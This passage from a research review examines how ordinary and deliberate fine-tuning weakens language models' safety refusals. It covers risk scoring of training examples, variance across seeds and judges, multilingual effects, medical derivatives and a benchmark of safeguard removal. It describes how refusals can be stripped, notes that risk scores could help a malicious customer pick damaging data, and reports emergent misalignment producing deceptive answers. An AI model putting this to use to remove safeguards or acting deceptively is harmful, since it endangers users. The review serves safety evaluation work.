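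If fine-tuning only disrupts a route, refusals should be easy to restore, and they were. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. Making replies open with a refusal cut it from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues take both results as signs that the model's knowledge of harm survived. The second is weak evidence, since the base Llama 2 model in the earlier experiment responded to a forced refusal in much the same way, despite having had no safety training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that a model can recognize harm without refusing. It reports that a model's internal states separate harmful from harmless conversations increasingly clearly as a harmful reply continues.

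If the routing account is right, a monitor that reads a model's middle layers should keep working after fine-tuning has weakened refusals, and a deployer could make use of that.

It is less clear how closely these experiments resemble fine-tuning that a business would accept. In the run that raised the harmful-response rate to 59.6%, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited, but most firms would reject that model. With LoRA, the same 100 examples raised the harmful-response rate to only 11.0%, and the MMLU score did not fall. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, the harmful-response rate reached 31.2%, while the MMLU score was still 63.2%. This result is more worrying for an honest customer, because the model's general performance would not reveal the problem.

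### Which training examples do the damage

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights throughout fine-tuning instead of comparing only the start and the end. They defined a "danger" direction, from the original model to a version trained on harmful data, and a "safety" direction, from the original model to a version with extra safety training. In all six combinations of three models and two ordinary datasets, the weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. In one model, Qwen3-8B, most of the drift happened while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed.

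The "danger direction" may not be entirely specific to danger. The researchers built it by training on requests and answers, so part of it could be the direction in which any such training moves a model. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful updates share their most powerful directions, which makes this more plausible. Comparing the drift with a third direction, built from harmless data, would help to settle the question.

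The same idea gives a risk score for each training example. The researchers calculate how a single example would change the weights. The score is the part of that change along the danger direction minus the part along the safety direction. To test it, they ranked the examples in Dolly, one of the ordinary datasets from the 2023 study, by score. They then took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. They did the same with an older method, which ranks examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them resemble those of harmful data.

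| Group of 1,000 examples | Harmful-response rate, ranked by risk score | Harmful-response rate, ranked by resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 71.3% | 9.6% |
| Second | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| Middle | 10.2% | 52.2% |
| Fourth | 7.3% | 27.6% |
| Lowest-ranked | 2.6% | 25.6% |

With the risk score, the rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 such comparisons. Scores from the 8-billion-weight model also predicted the order for a 32-billion-weight model, although the range was narrower (28.9% to 2.0%). A claim about "fine-tuning on Dolly" could therefore be true of one sample from the dataset and badly wrong about another of the same size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a malicious customer could also use the scores to pick the most damaging examples.

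The older method comes from He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who found that benign examples resembling harmful ones do more damage than other benign data. The results in the table count against that idea, but they cover only one model and one version of the ranking. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, resemblance did make some difference. They ranked examples by how closely their effect on the weights matched that of harmful data. When they fine-tuned the standard Llama 3.1 model on the 100 least similar examples, its harmful-response rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

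The behavior a training example teaches may matter more than how the example looks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer harmless requests it had been refusing can, under some conditions, also make it answer harmful ones. This could be a problem for firms like the clinic's supplier, which might fine-tune a model because it refuses too many reasonable medical questions.

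### Where the accounts conflict

The first-token and routing accounts are largely compatible. The routing account describes a change inside the model that could produce the change in output described by the first-token account. Guo and colleagues also took their internal measurements at the first token of the reply.

The sharper conflict is over timing. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiment with summarisation data, nearly all the damage came in the first ten updates. Springer and colleagues predict a slow start and a late acceleration, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed roughly that in most of their runs. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose a low learning rate to get a smooth path, and the damage from the summarisation data almost disappeared when training started gently. Both patterns may be real, under different training settings. Testing this would require fine-tuning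 one model on one dataset at several learning rates and checking it every few updates. The log-odds of refusal would be a better measure than the harmful-response rate, because in the toy example a steady decline in the log-odds produces a sudden collapse in refusals, even without a curved path.

Studies also conflict on whether screening the data could be enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues got a rate of 2.6% from their lowest-risk examples, while Guo and colleagues got 52.7% from their least harmful-looking ones. The two groups used different models, rankings and test questions, and the first used LoRA while the second trained all the weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated their test while training all the weights of Qwen3-8B and got rates from 10.7% for the riskiest group down to 2.6%, but they used a much lower learning rate than Guo and colleagues. Fine-tuning on the lowest-risk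 examples with Guo and colleagues' harsher settings would be a direct test. If refusals still collapsed, a provider could not base a robustness claim on a data filter alone and would have to limit the training settings too.

### Damage that a refusal test may miss

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusals. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user, and found that the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that misalignment can spread well beyond the task in the training data. A refusal test may miss it, because the tester sends only harmful requests and counts how often the model complies. A model could decline all 330 requests in the 2023 test and still give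 dangerous advice to the patient who asks about her tablets. To catch this, the tester also has to ask harmless questions and judge the quality of the answers.

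## What later measurements of ordinary fine-tuning found

Most studies of fine-tuning train one model per dataset with one combination of settings, because repeating the training is expensive. A single run can't show how much of a rise in harmful replies came from the data and how much from chance. Several groups have since repeated the experiment with ordinary data hundreds of times, and their results vary much more than the 2023 figures suggest.

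### Repeating the same fine-tuning run

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, fine-tuned two small open-weight models, a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They used Dolly and an equally large sample of Alpaca, the two text datasets from the 2023 study, again without the safety-related examples. They trained each model on each dataset five times, with different random seeds (numbers that determine random choices, such as the order of the examples), and saved a version after each of five epochs. This produced 100 versions, and a further experiment added 50.

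The researchers tested the models with SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and a safety judge recorded whether each reply complied. They ran the test at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and at 0.7, where it sometimes picks another.

Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations, but the size of the rise depended partly on the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, two versions of the Llama model that differed only in their seed complied with 73% and 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. A researcher who trained one model with a protective method and one without could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the method.

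When the researchers tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the results varied, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. A fine-tuned Llama model, given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students twice, produced a rebuke the first time and racist remarks the second. A claim about a fine-tuned model therefore needs more repeated tests than the same claim about the original.

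The other settings had less consistent effects. The higher temperature slightly raised the Llama versions' average compliance rate but made no clear difference to Mistral's. Llama's ranges overlapped so much that someone who trained only one version could have concluded the opposite. Over five epochs, compliance either kept rising or stayed at its new level, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate in 2023 fell with longer training.

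For the extra 50 versions, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, which did much less damage. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one epoch, although it ended slightly less safe than it began. Most of the harm therefore came from the new answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. This fits the first-token explanation, since a model's own answers already start the way it normally starts them, but the researchers did not test this.

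The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to versions without "Instruct" in their names, the label Meta and Mistral use for their chat models. This may only be an error in the links. If the group did start from models with little safety training, the results are less informative about how refusals are lost.

The group also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's hosted service, and the compliance rate fell. OpenAI's log showed that the service checked each new model against the company's usage policies before making it available. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds further safety measures during training or use. The lower rate is good for the service's customers, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on ordinary data leaves the model's weights as safe as before. Some of the fine-tuned model's replies to requests for hate speech also contained threats and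 sexual insults that the researchers had not seen in the original model's replies.

### Testing the version a customer would keep

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a team that includes three of Fraser's co-authors, looked for the version that does a customer's task best, which the 2023 experiments had not done. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on Alpaca and on four tasks with checkable answers: school maths problems (GSM8K), science questions that call for reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). They used four LoRA settings and five epochs for each combination, which gave them 400 versions to test.

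The researchers tested each version on 1,840 harmful questions from four sources, with Llama Guard 3 as the main judge. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two epochs and then less common again. Accuracy on the task was usually highest at the end, so a customer who chose by accuracy would tend to pick a late version, when much of the increase in harmful replies had reversed. On average, both 8-billion-weight models ended close to their starting rates of harmful replies, the 4-billion-weight Qwen model became safer, and only the smallest Llama model became less safe.

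The table gives the harmful-response rate before fine-tuning and for the most accurate version on each task.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Apart from the two misleading Qwen results for ARC, the largest rise is under eight percentage points and the others are under three. Fine-tuning would also have helped these customers a lot. For instance, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the maths problems from 45.9% to 68.5%.

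The researchers don't know why safety recovered in the later epochs. One possibility is overfitting, which Qi and colleagues suspected in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rising accuracy on the task doesn't rule this out, because task accuracy doesn't measure the model's other abilities.

### When a judge misreads a damaged model

The ARC training data consists of questions with one-letter answers. After training on it, the Qwen models often answered the safety questions with a single character too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. After reading the replies, Vishnubhotla and colleagues concluded that these labels reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. The rates of 48.7% and 35.8% in the table therefore mostly show that the models had stopped answering in sentences. In another of their examples, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a user who claimed to have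 killed a friend and asked for help destroying the evidence.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues think a judge should call incoherent replies safe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) instructs its judges to treat incoherent or repetitive answers as harmless. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has one label for gibberish and another for gibberish that contains harmful elements. The choice can decide the result. If a model answered 400 of 1,000 harmful requests with a single letter and refused the rest, its harmful-response rate would be 40% under a judge that called the letters unsafe and 0% under one that called them safe. A separate label is the most useful for a customer, who needs to know that the model is broken. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another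 language model, because unusually high values can reveal incoherent replies.

Judges can also give different results when the replies make sense. On the Alpaca versions, the group compared Llama Guard with the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures compliance instead of harm. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates because some replies answered the request without saying anything harmful. For the smallest Llama model, harmful replies could become rarer between the first epoch and the fifth while compliance increased. Someone reporting only one measure could therefore honestly claim that longer training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which measure they chose.

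Fraser and colleagues had found a similar gap with a third instrument, a Google tool that scores how offensive a text is likely to seem. The judge classified both their Llama and Mistral versions as complying with a request for insults to use on a relative at dinner. But the Llama reply was a harmless sentence about the economy, with a toxicity score of 0.04, while the Mistral reply was a list of obscenities that scored 0.90.

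The result also depends on which questions are used. After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, its harmful-response rate was well below the original model's on the SORRY-Bench questions but above it on another of the four sets, made up of 500 requests that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful. The same judge scored the same model on both sets.

Comparisons with human labels give mixed evidence about how accurately LLM judges identify unsafe replies. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labelled 136 of 300 replies from three fine-tuned models as unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled 150 as unsafe. The totals are close, but they don't show how often the two agreed on individual replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges do fairly well with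 explicit harms such as violence and poorly with advice in regulated fields such as finance. Much professional fine-tuning is for those regulated fields.

### How much depends on the model and the subject

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a software library for measuring lost refusals and comparing ways to restore them. To create test cases for it, they fine-tuned four open-weight models on up to five kinds of ordinary data each, for a total of 16 model-dataset pairs. All 16 received the same light fine-tuning, one epoch of LoRA with a low learning rate. They measured the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests, and the table shows the change in percentage points.

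| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 pairs. Training on Dolly lowered them considerably in every model. Training on code had almost no effect on the Qwen model but left the smaller Llama model refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. Seth and colleagues conclude that a customer has to test each fine-tuned model and can't infer the damage from the subject of the training data. They ran each pair only once. Fraser and colleagues found that results varied a lot with the seed, so the smallest changes could be due to chance, though a fall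 of 64.5 points is far too large for that.

Maths looks harmless in this table, and it looked nearly harmless for the same Llama 3.1 8B model in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K caused "substantial" safety loss in that model and in a small Gemma model. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes experiments that trained Llama 3.1 8B on a task and on safe behaviour at once, varying the balance between the two. Safety fell sharply over most of that range for maths and was much easier to preserve for code, which reverses the order in the table. Because of the added safety training, these results don't directly contradict the SafeTune figures, but they make it hard to call any subject safe in general.

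The original training may explain some of the variation between models. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that GSM8K training had a "highly uneven" effect overall, and that it raised the success rate of harmful requests only marginally in models whose developers had built safety into pre-training.

Averaging over seven tests also hides differences between them. The medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one set, HarmBench, and 22.1% in another, AdvBench. The two sets contain different requests and were scored by different judges. For AdvBench, the researchers used a program that checks whether a reply begins with a known refusal phrase. This program would miss a refusal that a fine-tuned model phrased in new words, so part of the gap may come from the judge.

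Seth and colleagues also describe a test in which general questions failed to reveal a problem specific to the product. They fine-tuned an assistant for credit decisions on 1,035 loan cases. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial requests about fair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of replies that leaked bias, for example by citing sex, religion or another protected characteristic, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model already handled these requests very poorly, so fine-tuning worsened an existing weakness. The sample may also have been tiny, since all the published fair-lending percentages are consistent with a test of 24 requests, which would mean refusals fell from two to none.

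### Changes that an English test misses

Nearly all these measurements used English for both training and testing. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They then tested each model with SORRY-Bench, in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers checked all of the benchmark's 440 translated requests and rewrote the faulty ones. The study covers 357 models, counting repeated runs and extra experiments.

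Gemma 3 4B is the clearest example of what an English test can miss. Training on the English examples hardly changed its compliance with harmful requests in English, and compliance in English tended to fall after training in another language. But when the researchers asked in Portuguese, the version trained on the Portuguese examples complied with four times as many harmful requests as the original model. If the clinic's supplier had fine-tuned this model for Portuguese-speaking patients and repeated only the provider's English test, it would probably have found nothing wrong.

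Part of that increase might come from the model getting better at Portuguese. Models usually complied less in other languages than in English before fine-tuning, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that training may have improved their command of those languages. That would help explain the increase, but the model would be no safer for its users. The measurements also include some translation error, because the judge read English translations of the replies. Reviewers found those translations accurate 94% of the time for Portuguese but only 74% for Irish and Tagalog.

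The study also tested whether strong training settings were to blame. The researchers repeated some runs with LoRA updates scaled to a quarter of their usual strength. These are the compliance rates for Gemma 3 1B, the model that changed most:

| Training language | Test language | Before | After gentler training | After stronger training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
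| Portuguese | English | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Hindi | English | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Hindi | Hindi | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |

Gentler training reduced the damage in four of the five rows and made no real difference in the fifth, but some damage remained in all five. The model answered harmless requests about as often as before, so the judge's ratings did not simply reflect a broken model.

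In other models, compliance with harmful requests fell after fine-tuning. The smallest Qwen model complied with 83.2% of harmful English requests before fine-tuning and 69.8% after stronger training on the English examples. It also answered harmless questions less often, which suggests that it had lost ability rather than become more cautious. After five epochs, compliance fell to zero in many models, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to the models collapsing.

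### Whether ordinary fine-tuning reliably does damage

This research can be read as showing that ordinary fine-tuning reliably makes models less safe. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, treat it as an observed fact that task-specific training "inevitably compromises safety" and build a mathematical theory of the trade-off. The results for general instruction data fit this reading well. Fine-tuning on either Dolly or Alpaca made both models in the 2023 study and both of Fraser and colleagues' open-weight models less safe. Dolly also made all four of Seth and colleagues' models less safe.

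"Inevitably" is too strong, because the average refusal rate of the maths version of Gemma 3 4B did not change, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful replies became rarer in some later epochs. The improvement in their 4-billion-weight Qwen model is also hard to dismiss as collapse, at least on GSM8K, where its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 72.8% while its harmful-response rate fell by more than 18 points.

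The other reading is that poor training choices and weak measurement are to blame. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) gives this some support, because it found that harmfulness rose with higher learning rates and suggests a lower rate as a simple protection. This reading explains the false alarm on ARC, the conclusions that changed with the judge or the questions, and the difference between an early version and the one a customer would keep.

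It fits poorly with the SafeTune results, in which a single gentle epoch on code removed most of one model's refusals. It also fits poorly with the two Canadian studies, because Fraser and colleagues measured much larger rises than Vishnubhotla and colleagues despite using a tenth of the learning rate. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets differed, but cautious settings clearly don't guarantee a small effect. Weak measurement also can't explain the result for Gemma 3 1B, which continued to answer ordinary questions normally while its compliance with harmful ones more than doubled.

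Some of the conflict comes from what each group counted. Fraser, Seth and Hawkins and their colleagues all measured mainly refusal or compliance, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly measured harmful content. A model that stops refusing but gives only harmless generalities looks less safe on the first kind of measure but not on the second. This difference can't explain all of the conflict, because the 2023 study counted only fully harmful replies and still found large increases. Researchers could test the explanation directly by taking the models in the SafeTune table, keeping the most accurate version from several runs with different seeds, and applying both measures to the same replies, with people checking a sample.

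On present evidence, ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and general instruction data does so most consistently, but neither the size nor the direction of the change can be predicted for a new combination of model and data. A provider therefore can't easily protect a robustness claim by leaving a margin for fine-tuning. A margin that covered all benign fine-tuning would have to allow the refusal rate to fall by more than 60 points, which would make the claim worthless. A margin of a few points might be realistic for one model, dataset and set of training settings, if the provider had repeated the run with several seeds and tested the resulting models in the languages that customers use.

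## Medical models built from general-purpose models

Researchers made most of the models in the previous section only to measure them. Medicine is a better place to study the derivatives that people adopt, because developers have released many medical models built on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Many clinics need an open-weight model that they can run themselves, because rules on patient data can make it difficult to send records to an outside company (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*).

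The gain in medical knowledge can be small. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026), in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, compared their own medical models with the general chat models from the same families. On multiple-choice medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67.2% and its Aloe counterpart 67.9%, while Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 67.0% and its Aloe counterpart 70.4%. When the gains are this small, the effect of medical training on safety could easily decide which model a clinic should use.

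### Comparing a derivative with its base

A paired comparison is the cleanest way to measure how medical training affects a model's robustness. A tester gives the same requests to a general model and to the medical model made from it, with the same configuration and judge, so that any difference comes from the training.

Comparing a medical model with a general model it wasn't built from can be badly misleading. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) warns that medical models may be less safe than general ones, and reports that the medical model Meditron-70B scored 0.29 on a safety index while Llama 3 70B scored 0.67. But Meditron-70B was built on Llama 2, so part of the gap may come from Meta's progress between the two generations. Nakao and Takemoto found that newer and larger models were generally safer, so this is a serious problem for any comparison across generations or sizes.

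Comparisons need care even when both models are from the same generation. The Aloe developers started from the pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, gave them medical and instruction training, merged the weights of several versions, and then added their own safety training. A clinic can compare Aloe with Meta's chat model to find out which is safer, but the difference reflects all these steps combined, so it doesn't show how much safety the medical fine-tuning removed.

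### Harmful requests in a medical setting

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on conversations in Japanese that press a model to break medical ethics. They based the conversations on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Each conversation has three turns and typically moves from a harmless question to a plainly harmful one. Two other language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and the researchers averaged their scores. A score of 1 or 2 means the tested model completely failed to refuse.

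They ran 2,345 conversations with each model. Two of the medical models, II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 models in the same test:

| Size | Qwen3 | Medical derivative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 5.60 | 4.50 | −1.10 |
| 32 billion weights | 6.40 | 4.85 | −1.55 |

Liu and colleagues report no significance test for these two differences, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Scores range from 1 to 10, so an average over 2,345 independent conversations would have a standard error below 0.1 however much the scores varied. Bias in the scoring is a bigger worry. Human annotators scored 327 replies from all the models, and their scores were within two points of the automatic ones 76.5% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but the automatic scores could still be biased against one model's style.

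Models did much worse as the conversations went on. Across all 22 models, the median score was about 9.5 on the first turn, 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Both II-Medical models fell below 4 by the third turn. A test with one question per conversation, like most of those in the previous sections, would miss this decline.

The six medical models in the study did even worse in English, so poor Japanese does not explain their low scores. But Liu and colleagues describe the English test only for the medical models, so the study does not show whether the gap between the base models and the medical models built from them is the same size in English.

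A second test produced much larger differences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, compiled 1,100 dangerous medical queries on subjects such as poisoning, overdose and drug interactions, and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe reply, and how often the reply contained concrete harmful guidance.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Concrete harmful guidance |
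|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (general) | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | 22.6% | 19.1% |

Chance could explain the two-point difference between the Qwen models, but not UltraMedical's increase from about 18 unsafe replies to about 673. All four Llama models come from the same family and have the same number of weights, yet the medical versions range from slightly to drastically less safe than Meta's chat model. A clinic that knew only that a model was "Llama 3.1 with medical training" could therefore predict very little about its safety.

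### A test with a simulated hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto tested models' actions rather than their advice. They had each model control a robot attendant in a simulated patient room, using 11 skills such as picking up an object. They then gave it 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give a patient medicine labelled for someone else. GPT-5.4 judged whether the model's response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

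The 72 models tested included 14 medical derivatives with general-purpose counterparts. Seven derivatives had lower violation rates than their counterparts. The medical models' violation rates averaged 3.4 percentage points lower, and a paired Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.451. If medical training had no systematic effect, a result at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time.

Medical training may still affect individual models, because an average near zero can result from large changes in opposite directions. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse than their general-purpose counterparts, while the UltraMedical models did better. Google's medical version of Gemma 3 did worse at 4 billion weights and better at 27 billion. Fourteen pairs are also too few to detect a modest overall effect.

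The result for UltraMedical is surprising because the version built on Llama 3.1 did so badly in Li and colleagues' test. The results may conflict because every Llama model in the robot study had a violation rate above 60%, which left medical training less room to raise it. Another possibility is that UltraMedical became worse at controlling the robot. Nakao and Takemoto checked that models would carry out harmless instructions, but they counted explicit refusals, which might miss a model that tried to obey and failed. Publishing the share of harmless tasks each model completed would help separate the two explanations.

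### Answers to ordinary patients

Patients give confused accounts, play down their drinking or ask how much of a medicine to take, mostly without trying to misuse anything. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, compared Qwen3-8B with a medically fine-tuned version on 240 cases in six groups of 40. Each case has a clean version and a harder one that is closer to how patients speak. The paper describes the fine-tuned model by its training data and does not name a public release, so it may be another laboratory model.

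In one group of paired cases, the harder version includes a claim that contradicts the evidence, for example when a patient denies drinking but blood tests suggest liver damage from alcohol. Qwen3-8B changed 9 of the 33 judgements it had got right in the clean version, and the medical model changed 14 of 28. When the harder version described urgent symptoms in everyday language, Qwen3-8B changed 8 of 38 and the medical model changed 10 of 34. Other pairs varied details such as a patient's sex, age or place of residence but kept the medical facts the same. This noticeably changed what Qwen3-8B picked out in 6 of 40 pairs, and what the medical model picked out in 13.

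Shen and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the medical version was worse on every safety measure. It scored higher than Qwen3-8B on their index of how well a model extracts facts from emotional accounts (0.27 against 0.05), although both scores are very poor. Their significance tests for reversals and bias compare the medical model with stronger models such as DeepSeek, not with Qwen3-8B. Comparing the published counts for Qwen3-8B and the medical model with Fisher's exact test, a standard check for a difference between two proportions, gives p = 0.11 for both the reversals under contradiction and the biased pairs. This check is rough because it ignores that both models saw the same cases. The reversal rate also leaves out cases that a model got wrong at first and right later. When those are included, Qwen3-8B was right in 26 of the 40 contradictory cases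 and the medical model in 20. The evidence points towards harm, but more cases would be needed to establish it.

In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) tested three general and three medical models on 200 real patient questions. One was about how many ibuprofen pills the person can take, which is almost exactly what the clinic's patient wanted to know. Three language models checked the answers for six kinds of risky language, such as dosing instructions and unhedged medical claims, and rated each kind from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if the patient acted on it. An answer's overall score is its highest rating.

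The overall averages were nearly the same, from 1.24 to 1.43, with overlapping confidence intervals. The differences lay in the kinds of risk, shown here as the change in average severity from the general model to the medical one:

| Pair | Dosing | High-alert medicines | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and BioMistral | −0.083 (p = 0.07) | −0.154 (p < 0.0001) | +0.195 (p = 0.008) |
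| Phi-3.5-mini and OpenBioLLM | −0.169 (p = 0.0003) | −0.086 (p = 0.0004) | +0.255 (p < 0.0001) |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Med42 | −0.125 (p = 0.013) | +0.020 (p = 0.98) | −0.093 (p = 0.14) |

Doshi suggests that the training method explains the pattern. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM had further pre-training on biomedical text, which may have made them sound certain. Med42's developers trained it on clinical instructions instead, and it did not become more overconfident.

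The comparison is too loose to establish this. OpenBioLLM is paired with Phi-3.5-mini but built on Llama 3, which has more than twice as many weights. Med42 is also built on Llama 3 but paired with the later Llama 3.1. The judges also disagreed a lot about overconfidence, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement read much like Cohen's kappa) of only 0.31, compared with 0.71 for dosing. Doshi replies that at least two of the three judges found the same direction of change in each pair. That makes the direction more believable, but not the exact size.

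A model that makes fewer dosing statements is not necessarily safer. The ratings measure potential harm, not whether the answer is right, so telling a patient that she can take 400 mg of a common painkiller scores 2 even when it is good advice. A model that avoids numbers gets a lower score, but the patient may still not know how many tablets are safe.

### What the base model's refusal score leaves out

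Medical fine-tuning can also improve clinical safety. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* reports that LoRA fine-tuning cut Llama 3.1 8B's violation rate from 87% to 42% on 1,000 difficult health conversations written by physicians. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), a medical model designed for safety scored well on both safety and effectiveness, while every general model scored lower on safety than on effectiveness. This second study did not compare the medical model with its own base model, so the difference may be due to something other than medical training.

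The figure of 87% is for Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning, and it looks odd beside that model's results elsewhere:

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,840 general harmful questions (Vishnubhotla and colleagues) | A harmful reply | 5.1% |
| 1,100 dangerous medical queries (Li and colleagues) | An unsafe reply | 1.6% |
| 270 harmful instructions to a robot (Nakao and Takemoto) | A breach of medical ethics | Above 60% |
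| 1,000 difficult health conversations (*Deployment protocol*) | A violation of the study's safety standard | 87% |

The tests use different judges and standards, so their rates can't be compared as measures of danger. But they show that a good refusal score is poor evidence of how a model will behave in clinical use. A provider could truthfully claim that this model rarely gives harmful replies to harmful questions, and a hospital could still find that it follows dangerous orders to a robot.

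There are two problems with applying a general-purpose model's robustness claim to a medical model built from it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which may make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The relevant inputs also change, from a list of harmful requests to questions from patients and staff. Rerunning the provider's test on the medical model would address the first problem but not the second, because the test counts refusals, which is the wrong measure for questions that deserve an answer.

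Tests of medical knowledge also do not show whether a model will give risky answers. On 50 questions for which physicians had listed the facts a good answer must include, Doshi found almost no correlation between how risky an answer was and how many of those facts it missed (−0.065, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.05). The clinic's supplier could therefore show that its model refuses harmful requests and knows the safe dose of a painkiller, and still not know whether the model would wrongly reassure a patient who had already taken too many tablets.

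## Open-weight models whose safeguards are removed on purpose

The developers of the medical models wanted better answers about medicine, and any loss of refusals was a side effect. Other people modify a model to make it stop refusing. They can try any change they like on an open-weight model, so deliberate removal of safeguards is the most extreme case for a robustness claim.

The 2023 studies showed that people could cheaply remove refusals from Llama 2. They did not show whether refusals are harder to remove from newer models, or whether a developer can train a model to make removal harder. One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model's refusals are hard to remove, since the attacker may have chosen poor training settings.

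### How TamperBench tests a model

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, KDD 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary releases from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, eight of them base models and eight post-trained. The other five were versions of Llama 3 8B that research groups had trained to resist attacks.

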